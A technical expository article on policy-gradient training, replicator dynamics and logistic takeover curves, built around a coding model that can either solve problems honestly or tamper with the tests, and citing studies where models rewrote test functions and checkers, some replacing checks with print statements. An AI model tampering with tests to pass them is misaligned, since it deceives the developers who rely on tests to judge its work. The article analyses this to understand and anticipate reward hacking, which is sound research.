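# Softmax policy gradients, replicator dynamics and the S-shaped takeover of a better-rewarded behaviour

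## Behaviours, shares and policy-gradient training

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces responses to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and an update to the first model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers often use this method where a computer can do the scoring, as with programming problems that come with tests. After enough updates, a way of responding that was rare at the start can replace all the others, much as a fitter type spreads through a population. Biologists describe that spread with the replicator equation.

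A coding model might have two ways to pass a problem's tests. It can try to write a correct program, which works 80% of the time, or it can tamper with the tests, which always works. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, the honest behaviour has a mean reward of 0.8 and the exploit 1. These numbers come from a toy model by the research group Geodesic, whose version has a third option that earns nothing.

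Researchers have built this choice into real training runs. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small open models on LeetCode programming problems and gave them write access to the function that runs the tests, but never prompted them to use it. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, set an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the answer and one for the checker, and let the model edit both. The training reward came from the checker, plus a small amount for formatting. The researchers separately scored whether the arithmetic was correct, but never used that score in training.

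The designer cares about that second score, but the analysis below does not use it. One behaviour is strictly better than another if its mean reward under the training signal is higher, regardless of what the designer wanted. In the example, tampering is strictly better than honest work, with a reward gap Δ of 0.2. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) argues that, for agents that work on whole code repositories, the reward only partly specifies the objective, so training reinforces a violation of the objective's intent just as it would a real solution.

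### What counts as a behaviour

A model can write the same correct program in a vast number of ways, too many to track individually, so the analysis groups responses into classes called behaviours. A behaviour's share p is the total probability of its responses, and its mean reward is the average over those responses. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of grouping, assigning every possible response to one of a few modes and summing the probabilities within each mode. The analysis also treats a whole response as a single action. This fits practice, since the reward usually arrives once, at the end, and many implementations make the same choice, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

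The analyst chooses where to draw the boundaries between behaviours, and the choice can matter a lot. In Wu and Tang's runs, many responses rewrote the tests from the first step, but the rewritten tests still contained real checks, which the model's own code failed. Tampering earned little reward, so its share fell. From about step 25 it came back, with print statements in place of the checks, and took over. If all tampering counts as one behaviour, its mean reward starts low and ends high. Splitting it into tampering that still checks something and tampering that checks nothing gives two behaviours with roughly steady rewards. The simple theory requires steady rewards, so the finer split is better here, though an analyst would probably not have known to make it in advance.

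### Logits and log-odds

A softmax policy gives each behaviour i a real number $z_i$, its logit, and turns the logits into shares:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The shares are positive and add up to one. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so only differences between logits matter. With two behaviours there is just one difference, and it equals the log-odds of the first behaviour:

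$$u = z_1 - z_2 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Share p | Odds | Log-odds u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.2 |

On this scale, the climb from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the climb from 10% to 50%, but on an ordinary plot of the share, the first climb is invisible. This difference is much of the reason a takeover looks sudden.

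### Expected reward

Training aims to raise the expected reward J, which is the average of the mean rewards weighted by the shares. Let p be the share of the exploit. Then

$$J = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2 = r_2 + p\,\Delta,$$

or 0.8 + 0.2p in the example. Someone who watches only the reward will notice very little for a long time: it stands at 0.802 when the exploit's share is 1% and at 0.82 when the share is 10%.

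The 80% may mean that the model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, or that it always solves four problems in five and never solves the fifth. If the exploit's share is the same on every problem, J and its gradient are the same in both cases.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model for which this weighted average is close to literally true. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to answer as one of two characters with about equal probability. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Then they ran reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. Alice's share rose from about one half to almost 1. In preliminary runs that scored randomly sampled responses, accuracy on the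 A questions rose from 0.30 to 0.60. The formula gives the same doubling if Alice is right 60% of the time and Bob, who refuses, never is. The construction is artificial, and the characters announce themselves by name, so the result shows that a model can behave as a mixture whose weights training shifts, but not whether ordinary models divide up this cleanly.

### The policy-gradient update

To climb J, one needs its gradient with respect to the logits. Training cannot compute that exactly, because it would have to score every possible response. It has only samples. The way round this is an identity from calculus: the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Apply it to each term of J and the gradient becomes an average over sampled responses,

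$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r\,\nabla \ln p_c\,\right],$$

where c is the behaviour that the sampled response shows and r is the reward it earned. Averages are easy to estimate: sample some responses, score them, and average the bracket.

The factor $\nabla \ln p_c$ is the score function. For a softmax, its components are $1-p_c$ for the logit of the sampled behaviour and $-p_j$ for the logit of every other behaviour j (Li, 2025, *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*). A well-rewarded sample raises its own logit and lowers the others, and the changes sum to zero.

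Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the resulting rule its name, REINFORCE. After each sample, every logit moves by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,(r-b)\,\frac{\partial \ln p_c}{\partial z_j}.$$

Here η is the learning rate and b is a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward and that must not depend on which behaviour it has just sampled. With the current expected reward as the baseline, r − b measures how much better than average the response did. That difference is the advantage. (In practice the algorithm has to estimate the baseline, for example from the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt.)

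Suppose the exploit's share is 1%, so that the baseline is 0.802. One sampled response can then have three outcomes:

| Sampled response | Probability | Advantage | Change in the exploit's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampers, passes | 1% | +0.198 | +0.392η |
| Honest, passes | 79.2% | +0.198 | −0.004η |
| Honest, fails | 19.8% | −0.802 | +0.016η |

The probability-weighted average is +0.004η. Honest successes push tampering down a little and honest failures push it up a little, and in this example the two effects almost exactly cancel. Almost all of the average therefore comes from the one response in a hundred that tampers.

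With a baseline of zero, the last column would read +1.98η, −0.02η and 0. The average would still be +0.004η, because the score function averages to zero and so subtracting any constant baseline from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged. The baseline does reduce the noise here: the standard deviation of the change from one response is about 0.20η without it and 0.04η with it. Williams had no analysis that favoured one baseline over another and reported only a general belief that comparing rewards with a running average worked better.

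Most current work on language models uses a relative of this rule called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the takeover curve.

### Following the expected update

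Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update equals the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward. For a softmax with one logit per behaviour, the expected change in each logit is therefore

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \eta\,p_i\,(r_i - J),$$

with time t counted in updates. Each logit moves by its behaviour's share times its behaviour's advantage. This is a mean-field equation: it treats the expected update as if it were the actual one and joins the separate steps into a smooth path. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) works with the same idealisation under the name of the infinite-sample limit.

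Sources differ in whether they give each behaviour its own logit, and this affects the speed of the takeover. In the example, each behaviour has one. The exploit's logit rises by 0.002η per update and the honest logit falls by the same amount, so the log-odds rise by 0.004η. Rad and colleagues, in their simplest two-way case, use a single logit for the pair, as Williams did for his logistic unit. The log-odds then rise half as fast for a given η, so the curve keeps its shape but every waiting time doubles.

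The mean-field path approximates a real run reasonably well when the steps are small and there are enough samples. The steps must be small because the formula uses the share before the update, which is inaccurate if the share changes much during the step. Enough samples are needed to limit the sampling noise, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift, the random wandering of gene frequencies in a finite population. They note that the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of responses in a group. At a share of 1%, the noise from a single response (0.04η) is ten times the expected change (0.004η), so it takes about a hundred responses to make the two equal within one update. Small steps can partly substitute for large batches, because the noise has time to average out if the share barely moves over hundreds of updates.

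The approximation is weakest at the start, when the exploit is rare. Barzdukas and colleagues trained on batches of 256 responses, 8 to each of 32 prompts. A behaviour with a share of 0.1% is absent from 77% of such batches, so its early growth comes in jumps, and two runs from the same starting point can start growing it quickly at quite different training steps. Geodesic simulated this with small batches and large steps. From some starting points, the mean-field path settled on the honest behaviour for the whole run, but a few of the sampled runs found the exploit early and learned that instead.

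The equation also differs from a neural network in a way that more samples cannot fix. A network has no separate parameter for tampering, since its parameters affect all behaviours at once. Li separates the change in the logits that the algorithm specifies from the matrix of derivatives that relates the logits to the parameters. The equation covers only the change in the logits, so its η is an effective rate that one has to fit to a run and cannot copy from the optimiser's settings.

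### The open question is the timetable

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, under the mean-field equation, the share of every behaviour with less than the highest mean reward goes to zero. This holds if the logits start out finite, meaning every behaviour starts with a positive share. A run can still look honest for a long time before this happens. When Geodesic started the exploit at a low share, their model first learned the honest solution and turned towards the exploit only with further training.

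The proof does not determine the shape of the curve in between. Two numbers describe most of it. The midpoint is the training step at which the better behaviour's share reaches one half, and the slope is how fast the share is rising at that step. Both could depend on the starting share p0, the reward gap Δ, the learning rate η and the learning rule. From a start of 1%, the exploit's log-odds must rise by 4.6 to reach the midpoint. At the worked example's rate of 0.004η per update, that would take over a thousand updates even with η = 1, but the rate changes as the share grows, in a way that depends on the learning rule.

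## The replicator equation and the logistic curve

In the simplest kind of takeover, the better behaviour's log-odds rise by the same amount at every step. Shares move this way under the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population when the successful ones multiply. Some learning rules follow the equation exactly and others only resemble it. For a population of several types, it is

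$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Here $x_i$ is type i's share of the population, $r_i$ is that type's growth rate, and $\bar r$ is the average growth rate, weighted by the shares. Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced the equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* to model contests between animals. According to *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), the equation got its name five years later and had already appeared in population genetics and in work on chemical networks.

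Suppose type i has $n_i$ members, and each produces offspring of its own type at the rate $r_i$, so that $n_i$ grows exponentially. The whole population then grows at the average rate $\bar r$. The type's share $x_i$ is $n_i$ divided by the total population, so its relative growth rate is $r_i - \bar r$. Multiplying by $x_i$ gives the replicator equation, $\dot x_i = x_i(r_i - \bar r)$. A type therefore gains share only if it grows faster than the average. For example, a type that grows at 3% a year loses share in a population that grows at 4%. The factor $x_i$ appears because only existing members have offspring.

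To apply this to learning, Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, treat the population as a single learner, a type's share as the probability that the learner picks an action, and fitness as reward. With a learning rate η to set the pace, the shares of behaviours then obey

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \eta\,p_i\,(r_i - J).$$

The replicator equation has the same right-hand side as the equation for the ordinary softmax gradient, but it gives the rate of change of a share rather than of a logit. For a softmax policy to follow the replicator equation, each logit has to move at the rate $\eta\,(r_i - J)$, with no factor $p_i$. The logit of a behaviour with a share of 0.1% then moves as fast as that of a common behaviour with the same advantage.

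### Absent behaviours stay absent

If a behaviour's share is zero, the right-hand side of the equation is zero too, so the share stays at zero however high the behaviour's reward would be. Training of this kind can therefore make an existing exploit more common but can't introduce a new one. Under the best-response dynamics that Hofbauer and Sigmund also survey, by contrast, a few members of the population at a time switch to whatever strategy is currently best, even if nobody has used it before.

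A finite population can also lose a type by chance. In a model from *Population Genetics and Evolution* (Krug, 2018) with a fixed number of individuals, a single mutant with a 2% advantage has only about a 2% chance of taking over a large population, and otherwise it dies out. A softmax policy cannot permanently lose a behaviour this way, because every behaviour's share stays positive, but its samples can miss a very rare behaviour for many steps.

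### Average reward rises at a rate set by the variance

If each behaviour's mean reward is constant, the expected reward J changes only because the shares do:

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \sum_i r_i\,\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \eta \sum_i p_i\,r_i\,(r_i - J) = \eta \sum_i p_i\,(r_i - J)^2.$$

The last step subtracts $J\sum_i p_i(r_i - J)$, which is zero because advantages average to zero. The result is the learning rate times the variance of the behaviours' mean rewards. The expected reward therefore never falls, and it stops rising only when all behaviours with a nonzero share have the same mean reward. Krug presents this as a simple version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the geneticist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930.

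This variance is much smaller than the variance of the rewards in a training batch. In the coding example, when tampering has a share of 1%, the variance between the two mean rewards is about 0.0004, while the variance of individual rewards is 0.16, four hundred times as large. Nearly all of the variance in individual rewards arises because some honest attempts pass and others fail. This variation contributes nothing to dJ/dt because the calculation treats the success rate of honest attempts as fixed.

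Biologists have argued for decades about what Fisher's theorem means, partly because the simple version assumes constant growth rates. If a type's growth rate depends on how common the other types are, the rate of change of the average growth rate has a second term, and the average can fall. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) gives both terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, with the payoffs that Bloembergen and colleagues use, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defectors always do better than cooperators, so they spread, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 1.

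Baez proves a version that still holds in this case. The variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the distribution of types changes, measured with the Fisher information metric, which counts a given change in a small share as larger than the same change in a big one. Variance in fitness therefore guarantees that the distribution changes, but not that average fitness rises. Continuous time also matters. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that if fitness means the factor by which a type multiplies in one generation, its average rises by the variance divided by the mean.

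### The two-behaviour case

Let p be the exploit's share and 1 − p the share of the honest behaviour. The expected reward is $J = r_2 + p\Delta$, so the exploit's advantage is

$$r_1 - J = \Delta - p\Delta = \Delta\,(1-p).$$

Putting this into the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,p\,(1-p) = s\,p\,(1-p), \qquad s = \eta\Delta.$$

The exploit's share grows slowly near zero, because there is little of it to reinforce, and near one, because the average reward then comes mostly from the exploit, so the exploit's own reward is only slightly above it.

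The equation becomes simpler in log-odds. Since $u = \ln p - \ln(1-p)$, its derivative with respect to p is $1/p + 1/(1-p)$, which equals $1/[p(1-p)]$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\cdot s\,p\,(1-p) = s.$$

The two factors that slowed the share at either end have cancelled. The log-odds rise in a straight line, $u(t) = u_0 + st$, and turning them back into a share gives the logistic curve:

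$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_0 + st)}}.$$

The share p reaches one half when its log-odds u is 0, so the midpoint is at step $-u_0/s$. There, p(1 − p) is one quarter, so the slope is s/4. Going from 10% to 90% raises the log-odds from −2.20 to +2.20, so the 10–90 width is 4.39/s steps.

The starting share affects only the midpoint. The learning rate and the reward gap enter only through their product, so nobody can tell from the curve alone whether a fast takeover came from a large gap or a large learning rate. Dividing the wait by the width removes s and leaves $-u_0/4.39$. This ratio is 1.6 for a start of 0.1% and 3.1 for a start of one in a million, so the rarer an exploit is at the start, the shorter its takeover is relative to the wait.

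Population geneticists use the same equation for a gene variant spreading through an asexual population, and call s the selection coefficient. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, defines s from the change in the ratio of mutants to the original type, and shows that in the simple case it equals the difference between their growth rates. Many experimenters had instead reported the ratio of the growth rates. Comparing rewards by their ratio would be the same mistake. An exploit that earns 1.0 against 0.8 earns 25% more than its competitor, and one that earns 0.3 against 0.1 earns three times as much. Under the replicator equation both take over at the same speed, because the difference in reward is 0.2 in each case.

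Epidemiologists estimate s by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of a new virus variant's frequency, as *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* explains. But a variant can grow rapidly in one place by luck. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* (Gill, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that looked for variants of the COVID-19 virus with an advantage in several provinces at once, because a single superspreading event was unlikely to explain their growth. Repeated training runs from the same starting model can likewise help distinguish a behaviour's advantage from luck.

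### A worked example

In the coding example the reward gap is 0.2, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives s = 0.02 per step. If the exploit starts with a probability of 0.1%, its initial log-odds are −6.91.

| Step | Exploit's share | Rise per step, in percentage points | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.800 |
| 116 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.802 |
| 235 | 10% | 0.18 | 0.820 |
| 345 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.900 |
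| 455 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.980 |
| 575 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.998 |

The share takes about 220 steps to rise from 10% to 90%. At the midpoint it is rising 250 times as fast as at the start, although s has not changed.

If the exploit starts at 0.01% instead, its log-odds have to rise by an extra ln 10, or 2.3, which takes 115 more steps. The midpoint moves to step 460, and the curve keeps the same shape. Making an exploit ten times rarer before training therefore delays the takeover by a fixed number of steps, about half the width of the takeover. Halving the reward gap has a larger effect in this example, moving the midpoint from step 345 to step 691 and doubling the width.

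### Why steady growth looks sudden

The exploit's log-odds rise by 0.02 at both step 10 and step 345, although a plot of its share against training steps looks flat for the first two hundred steps and then seems to take off. While the share is small, it grows almost exponentially, by about 2% of its current value per step. An exponential curve has no natural take-off point, so where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the plot. If the vertical axis stops at 1%, the curve climbs from a quarter of the plot's height to the top between steps 46 and 116, a stretch that looks flat on the full scale.

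*Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* describes the same pattern for an advantageous gene variant, which spends most of its time at low frequency. The paper suggests that simulations measure the spread over a short period when the variant is already fairly common, then extrapolate along the straight line. In the worked example, extrapolating from shares of 2.0% at step 150 and 5.2% at step 200 would predict the midpoint to within a few steps. The paper warns that this method fails if the strength of selection depends on the share.

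In a logistic takeover, the better-rewarded behaviour eventually takes over from any positive starting share and with any positive reward gap. A small change in either moves the midpoint a little. The takeover therefore has no critical value like that of a phase transition in physics, where a system's state changes abruptly when a parameter crosses that value, as when water freezes. Near the critical value, a small change in the parameter can change the outcome as well as the timing.

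Logistic growth can look like a threshold when training runs have a fixed length. Suppose a researcher stops every run at step 345 and compares three values of s, all with a starting share of 0.1%. The exploit ends at 3% when s = 0.01, at 50% when s = 0.02 and at 97% when s = 0.03, which seems to show a critical reward gap somewhere in the middle. But after twice as many steps, the run with s = 0.01 also reaches 50%. A real threshold would not move with the length of the run, as this one does.

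The equation has a threshold at a gap of zero. As Krug shows, the sign of s decides which of the two types wins. If honest work passes 80% of the time, an exploit that passes 81% eventually takes over, and one that passes 79% dies away. But change is slow near the threshold. With a gap of 0.01 and the same learning rate, the midpoint is at about step 6,900, so a short run would show almost no difference between the two cases.

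### When the curve is not logistic

The derivation assumed that s is constant. One way for that to fail is for the rewards to depend on the shares. Suppose a grader has no answer key and scores each response by the fraction of other responses that agree with it. With two possible answers, the first earns p and the second earns 1 − p, so the gap is 2p − 1 and

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p\,(1-p)\,(2p-1).$$

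An answer now takes over if it starts at 51% and disappears if it starts at 49%. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this kind of threshold an invasion barrier, because a newcomer can spread only if its starting share is above it. The logistic case has no such threshold. If the grader instead rewards disagreement, the gap is 1 − 2p, and the two answers settle at half each from any starting mixture. When payoffs vary linearly with the shares, the only other possibilities for two types are a permanent tie and one type winning from every starting mixture. Even when one type always wins, the curve need not be logistic. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the defectors' lead shrinks from 2 to 1 as they spread, so their log-odds rise more and more slowly.

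The gap can also change with time, for instance because the model gets better at the task. This case is more tractable. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, start from a learner that keeps a running total of each action's payoff and takes the softmax of the totals. They show that the learner's probabilities obey the replicator equation, with no need for the payoffs to stay constant. For two behaviours this means that the log-odds equal their starting value plus the accumulated gap:

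$$u(t) = u_0 + \eta \int_0^t \Delta(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

If, in the worked example, the honest success rate jumps from 80% to 90% at step 100, the gap halves and the midpoint moves from step 345 to step 591. If the honest success rate reaches 100%, the gap is zero and the exploit's share stops changing. A learning rate that changes during training bends the log-odds line in the same way, and plotting the log-odds against the cumulative learning rate straightens it.

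If the learning rule follows the replicator equation, the slope of the log-odds plot at any step, divided by the learning rate, is the reward gap at that step. A falling line means a negative gap. In Wu and Tang's runs, tampering lost share before it took over. The gap for tampering as a whole started negative and became positive, so no single logistic curve could fit.

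## Cross learning and the theorem of Börgers and Sarin

Cross learning is a simple rule whose expected update is exactly the replicator equation. It acts directly on the shares, with no logits. The rule comes from psychology, where the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller developed a theory between 1951 and 1955 of learning as a change in the probabilities of a fixed set of responses. Flood (1952), in *On Stochastic Learning Theory*, set out the theory's main assumption that the next probabilities depend only on the current ones, the response just made and what followed it. The dependence is linear, so food after a left turn might, for example, move the probability of turning left a tenth of the way to 1. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, applied the theory to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs in avoidance training and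 people choosing between two options.

Cross (1973), in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*, brought the theory to economics, with firms and markets in place of rats. In the version that economists now call Cross learning, the size of each move depends on the payoff. Suppose the learner samples behaviour i and earns a reward r between 0 and 1. With a step size θ, the shares change as follows:

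$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + \theta r\,(1-p_i), \qquad p_j \leftarrow p_j - \theta r\,p_j \quad \text{for every other } j.$$

The sampled behaviour's share moves a fraction θr of the way to 1, and every other share shrinks by the same fraction. REINFORCE with a zero baseline adds the same amounts to the logits instead of the shares, which gives a different curve. Cross's own rule has θ = 1, so a single reward of 1 makes the sampled behaviour certain.

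The rule never lowers the share of the behaviour it has just sampled, even if the reward was far below average. A behaviour loses share only when another is sampled and receives a positive reward. Engineers who independently developed the pass/fail version called it "linear reward-inaction", because only a success changes the shares.

### The expected change

Let $r_i$ be the mean reward of behaviour i. With probability $p_i$ the learner samples i, whose share then rises by $\theta r_i(1-p_i)$ on average. With probability $p_j$ it samples a competitor j, and the share of i falls by $\theta r_j p_i$ on average. Adding these up gives

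$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\Delta p_i] &= p_i\,\theta r_i\,(1-p_i) - \sum_{j\neq i} p_j\,\theta r_j\,p_i \\
&= \theta p_i\Big[r_i - p_i r_i - \sum_{j\neq i} p_j r_j\Big] \\
&= \theta p_i\Big[r_i - \sum_j p_j r_j\Big] \\
&= \theta p_i\,(r_i - J).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line factors out $\theta p_i$, and the third puts $p_i r_i$ back into the sum, which then equals the expected reward J. The result is exact for any step size up to 1, and it still holds when rewards are random because the update is linear in r.

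In the coding example, suppose the exploit has a share of 0.1 and earns 1, honest work always earns 0.8, and θ is 0.05. The learner samples the exploit one time in ten, and the exploit's share then rises by 0.05 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.045. The other nine times, its share falls by 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.004, even though it earns more than honest work. The average change is 0.0045 − 0.0036 = +0.0009, which matches θp(1 − p)Δ. The standard deviation of one update is about 0.015, sixteen times the average change.

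A baseline would again leave the average unchanged, but it would make some rewards negative, and the rule can then produce negative shares. A behaviour with a share of 0.1% that scored 0.2 below the baseline would lose about one percentage point, leaving its share below zero.

According to *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design* (Norman, 2023), Börgers, Morales and Sarin showed in 2004 that a learning rule's performance in a constant environment improves from each period to the next only if the rule has a generalised Cross form. This form allows certain linear rescalings of the payoffs before the update.

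### The theorem

The calculation above covers one update from a known share. After several updates the share is random, and its average need not follow the replicator curve, because p(1 − p) averaged over uncertain shares is smaller than p(1 − p) at the average share. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that this difference disappears when the steps are small. In their game, two players each have a finite list of actions. After every round, each player updates by Cross's rule, using only their own action and payoff.

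Norman restates the theorem to study algorithms that set prices. The learners and the replicator equation start from the same shares. The step size θ goes to zero while the number of rounds m grows, so that mθ goes to a fixed, finite time t. The learners' shares after m rounds then converge in probability to the solution of the replicator equation at time t. This means that, for any positive tolerance, the probability that the shares differ from the solution by more than that tolerance goes to zero.

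One unit of time t in the theorem is 1/θ rounds, so a learner with θ = 0.001 takes a thousand rounds to cover one unit. If we count time in rounds instead, θ takes the place of the learning rate η in the replicator equation.

A single learner with a fixed scorer is the special case in which the opponent has only one action. Its rewards are steady, and with two behaviours the limit is the logistic curve. In a real game, each player's rewards shift as the other learns. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 in three games and plotted their paths over arrows showing the direction of change under the replicator equation. The paths followed the arrows closely, even in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In that game, the equation's solutions circle the even mixture without settling.

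### Why the noise vanishes

Covering a fixed time t takes t/θ updates. Each update has an expected change of order θ, so the expected changes add up to order t however small θ is. The random part of each update is also of order θ, but the random parts of different updates are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The total variance is of order (t/θ) × θ² = tθ, which goes to zero with θ.

In the coding example, a share of 10% is expected to rise by about 1.8 percentage points in one unit of time. With θ = 0.05, one unit of time takes 20 updates, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, more than three times the expected rise. With θ = 0.0005, it takes 2,000 updates, and the standard deviation is about 0.66 points.

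Early errors also grow as the share grows. A run that happens to double a rare exploit's share stays ahead and reaches the midpoint 69 updates sooner if θ = 0.05. The theorem limits how far such errors can grow by fixing t before θ shrinks.

### Settling on the worse behaviour

The theorem does not cover a learner that keeps a fixed step size forever. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, analysed this case for two behaviours with pass/fail rewards. Their example is a fund whose owners move money towards whichever of two traders has just done well. With a fixed step size, the better trader's share always converges to 0 or 1. If the worse trader can succeed at all, that trader has a positive probability of ending up with the whole fund.

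The reason is that a rare behaviour can shrink faster than the learner gets round to trying it. As long as the learner samples only honest responses, each honest pass multiplies the exploit's share by 1 − θ. From a start of 1%, with θ = 0.05 and an 80% honest pass rate, the shrinking shares add up to an expected 0.25 samples of the exploit over the whole infinite future. So the learner will probably never sample it again. Lamberton and colleagues prove that the chance of settling on the worse behaviour, whose pass rate is q, is at least

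$$(1-p_0)^{1/(q\theta)},$$

or 78% in this case. They also prove an upper bound, which goes to zero with the step size.

The table gives both bounds for the coding example, with the exploit starting at 1%. The last column estimates the chance that the exploit dies out as roughly $e^{-0.46\,p_0/\theta}$. This estimate treats the exploit's early spread as a branching process, the standard model of extinction in a small population.

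| Step size θ | Midpoint of the logistic curve, in updates | Proved bound on the chance that honest work wins | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 460 | at least 78% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 2,300 | at least 28% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 23,000 | at most 99% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 230,000 | at most 10% | almost 0 |

The estimate depends on the ratio of the exploit's starting share, p0, to θ. One success adds roughly θ to a rare behaviour's share, so when θ is 0.05, one success adds five times the exploit's starting share. The replicator equation still predicts a takeover at step 460, but a takeover happens in only about one run in eleven. The replicator curve describes single runs well only when θ is much smaller than p0.

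This risk depends on the reward levels as well as the gap between them. If honest work never passed and the exploit passed 20% of the time, the gap would still be 0.2 and the replicator curve would be the same. But honest work could never gain share, so the exploit would always take over eventually.

Many theorems show that a random process will not settle at an unstable point, but they assume some noise at that point to push the process away. Cross learning has no noise there, because the noise shrinks to zero with the share. Lamberton and colleagues call the point a "noiseless trap".

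A learner can avoid settling on the worse behaviour by shrinking its steps at the right rate. If update n has a step size of 1/(n + 1), the learner is certain to settle on the better behaviour, whatever the two pass rates. But the sum of these steps grows very slowly, so in the coding example the mean-field path from 1% to one half would take more than ten billion updates. If the steps shrink like a lower power of 1/n, such as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the learner can again settle on the worse behaviour.

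Other learning rules avoid the trap without a schedule. *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2004) studies Erev and Roth's rule, in which a player chooses each action in proportion to the total reward that action has earned so far. Each new reward matters less as the totals grow, and the probability of settling at an unstable point is zero. *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate* (Robertson, Chu and colleagues) proves that REINFORCE reaches the best policy at any constant learning rate, because it keeps sampling every action.

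### Penalties and probability matching

Cross's rule has only rewards, but in Bush and Mosteller's theory an outcome can also lower the probability of the response that led to it. The working-paper version of Börgers and Sarin's article gives conditions under which a Bush–Mosteller learner follows the replicator equation in the limit. When these conditions fail, the replicator process is still important, but there is also a second effect, which Börgers and Sarin call "Probability Matching".

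The name comes from guessing experiments. If a light on the left comes on in 70% of trials and a light on the right in the rest, many people guess left about 70% of the time. They are correct 58% of the time, whereas always guessing left would make them correct 70% of the time.

A linear rule with penalties can produce this behaviour. Suppose a pass moves the sampled behaviour's share a fraction θ of the way to 1, as before, and a fail moves it a fraction θ of the way to 0, with the competitor taking the difference. If the two behaviours fail with probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$, and p is the share of the first, the expected change is

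$$\theta\left[(f_2-f_1)\,p(1-p) + f_2(1-p)^2 - f_1p^2\right] = \theta\left[f_2(1-p) - f_1p\right].$$

The passes contribute the replicator term, which contains p(1 − p), and the fails contribute the rest. The share stops changing at $f_2/(f_1+f_2)$. In the guessing experiment, left fails 30% of the time and right fails 70%, so the learner ends up guessing left 70% of the time.

With such a rule, an exploit that fails 10% of the time would settle at a share of two thirds if honest work fails 20% of the time. An exploit that never fails would still take over, but its share would rise fastest at the start instead of following an S-curve, because every honest failure transfers some share to the exploit even if the learner has never tried it. With θ = 0.05, the exploit would reach a share of one half after about 69 updates, even from a share of zero. A logistic takeover therefore starts slowly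 because its rule can strengthen a behaviour only after the learner has sampled it.

### Many learners and large batches

Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, model a population in which each member has its own shares and learns by Cross's rule. The population's state is the distribution of these shares, which evolves according to a partial differential equation called the replicator continuity equation. If everyone starts with the same shares, this equation reduces to the ordinary replicator equation.

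If the learners start with different shares, the population's average share takes longer to rise from 10% to 90% than each learner's does. Suppose θΔ = 0.01, half the learners start the better behaviour at 0.1%, and the other half start it at 10%. Each learner takes 439 updates to go from 10% to 90%, but the average takes about 750, because the half that started higher reaches 90% before the other half reaches 10%. A language model's share, averaged over prompts, would also rise more slowly if the exploit started out more common on some prompts than on others and training changed each prompt's share separately.

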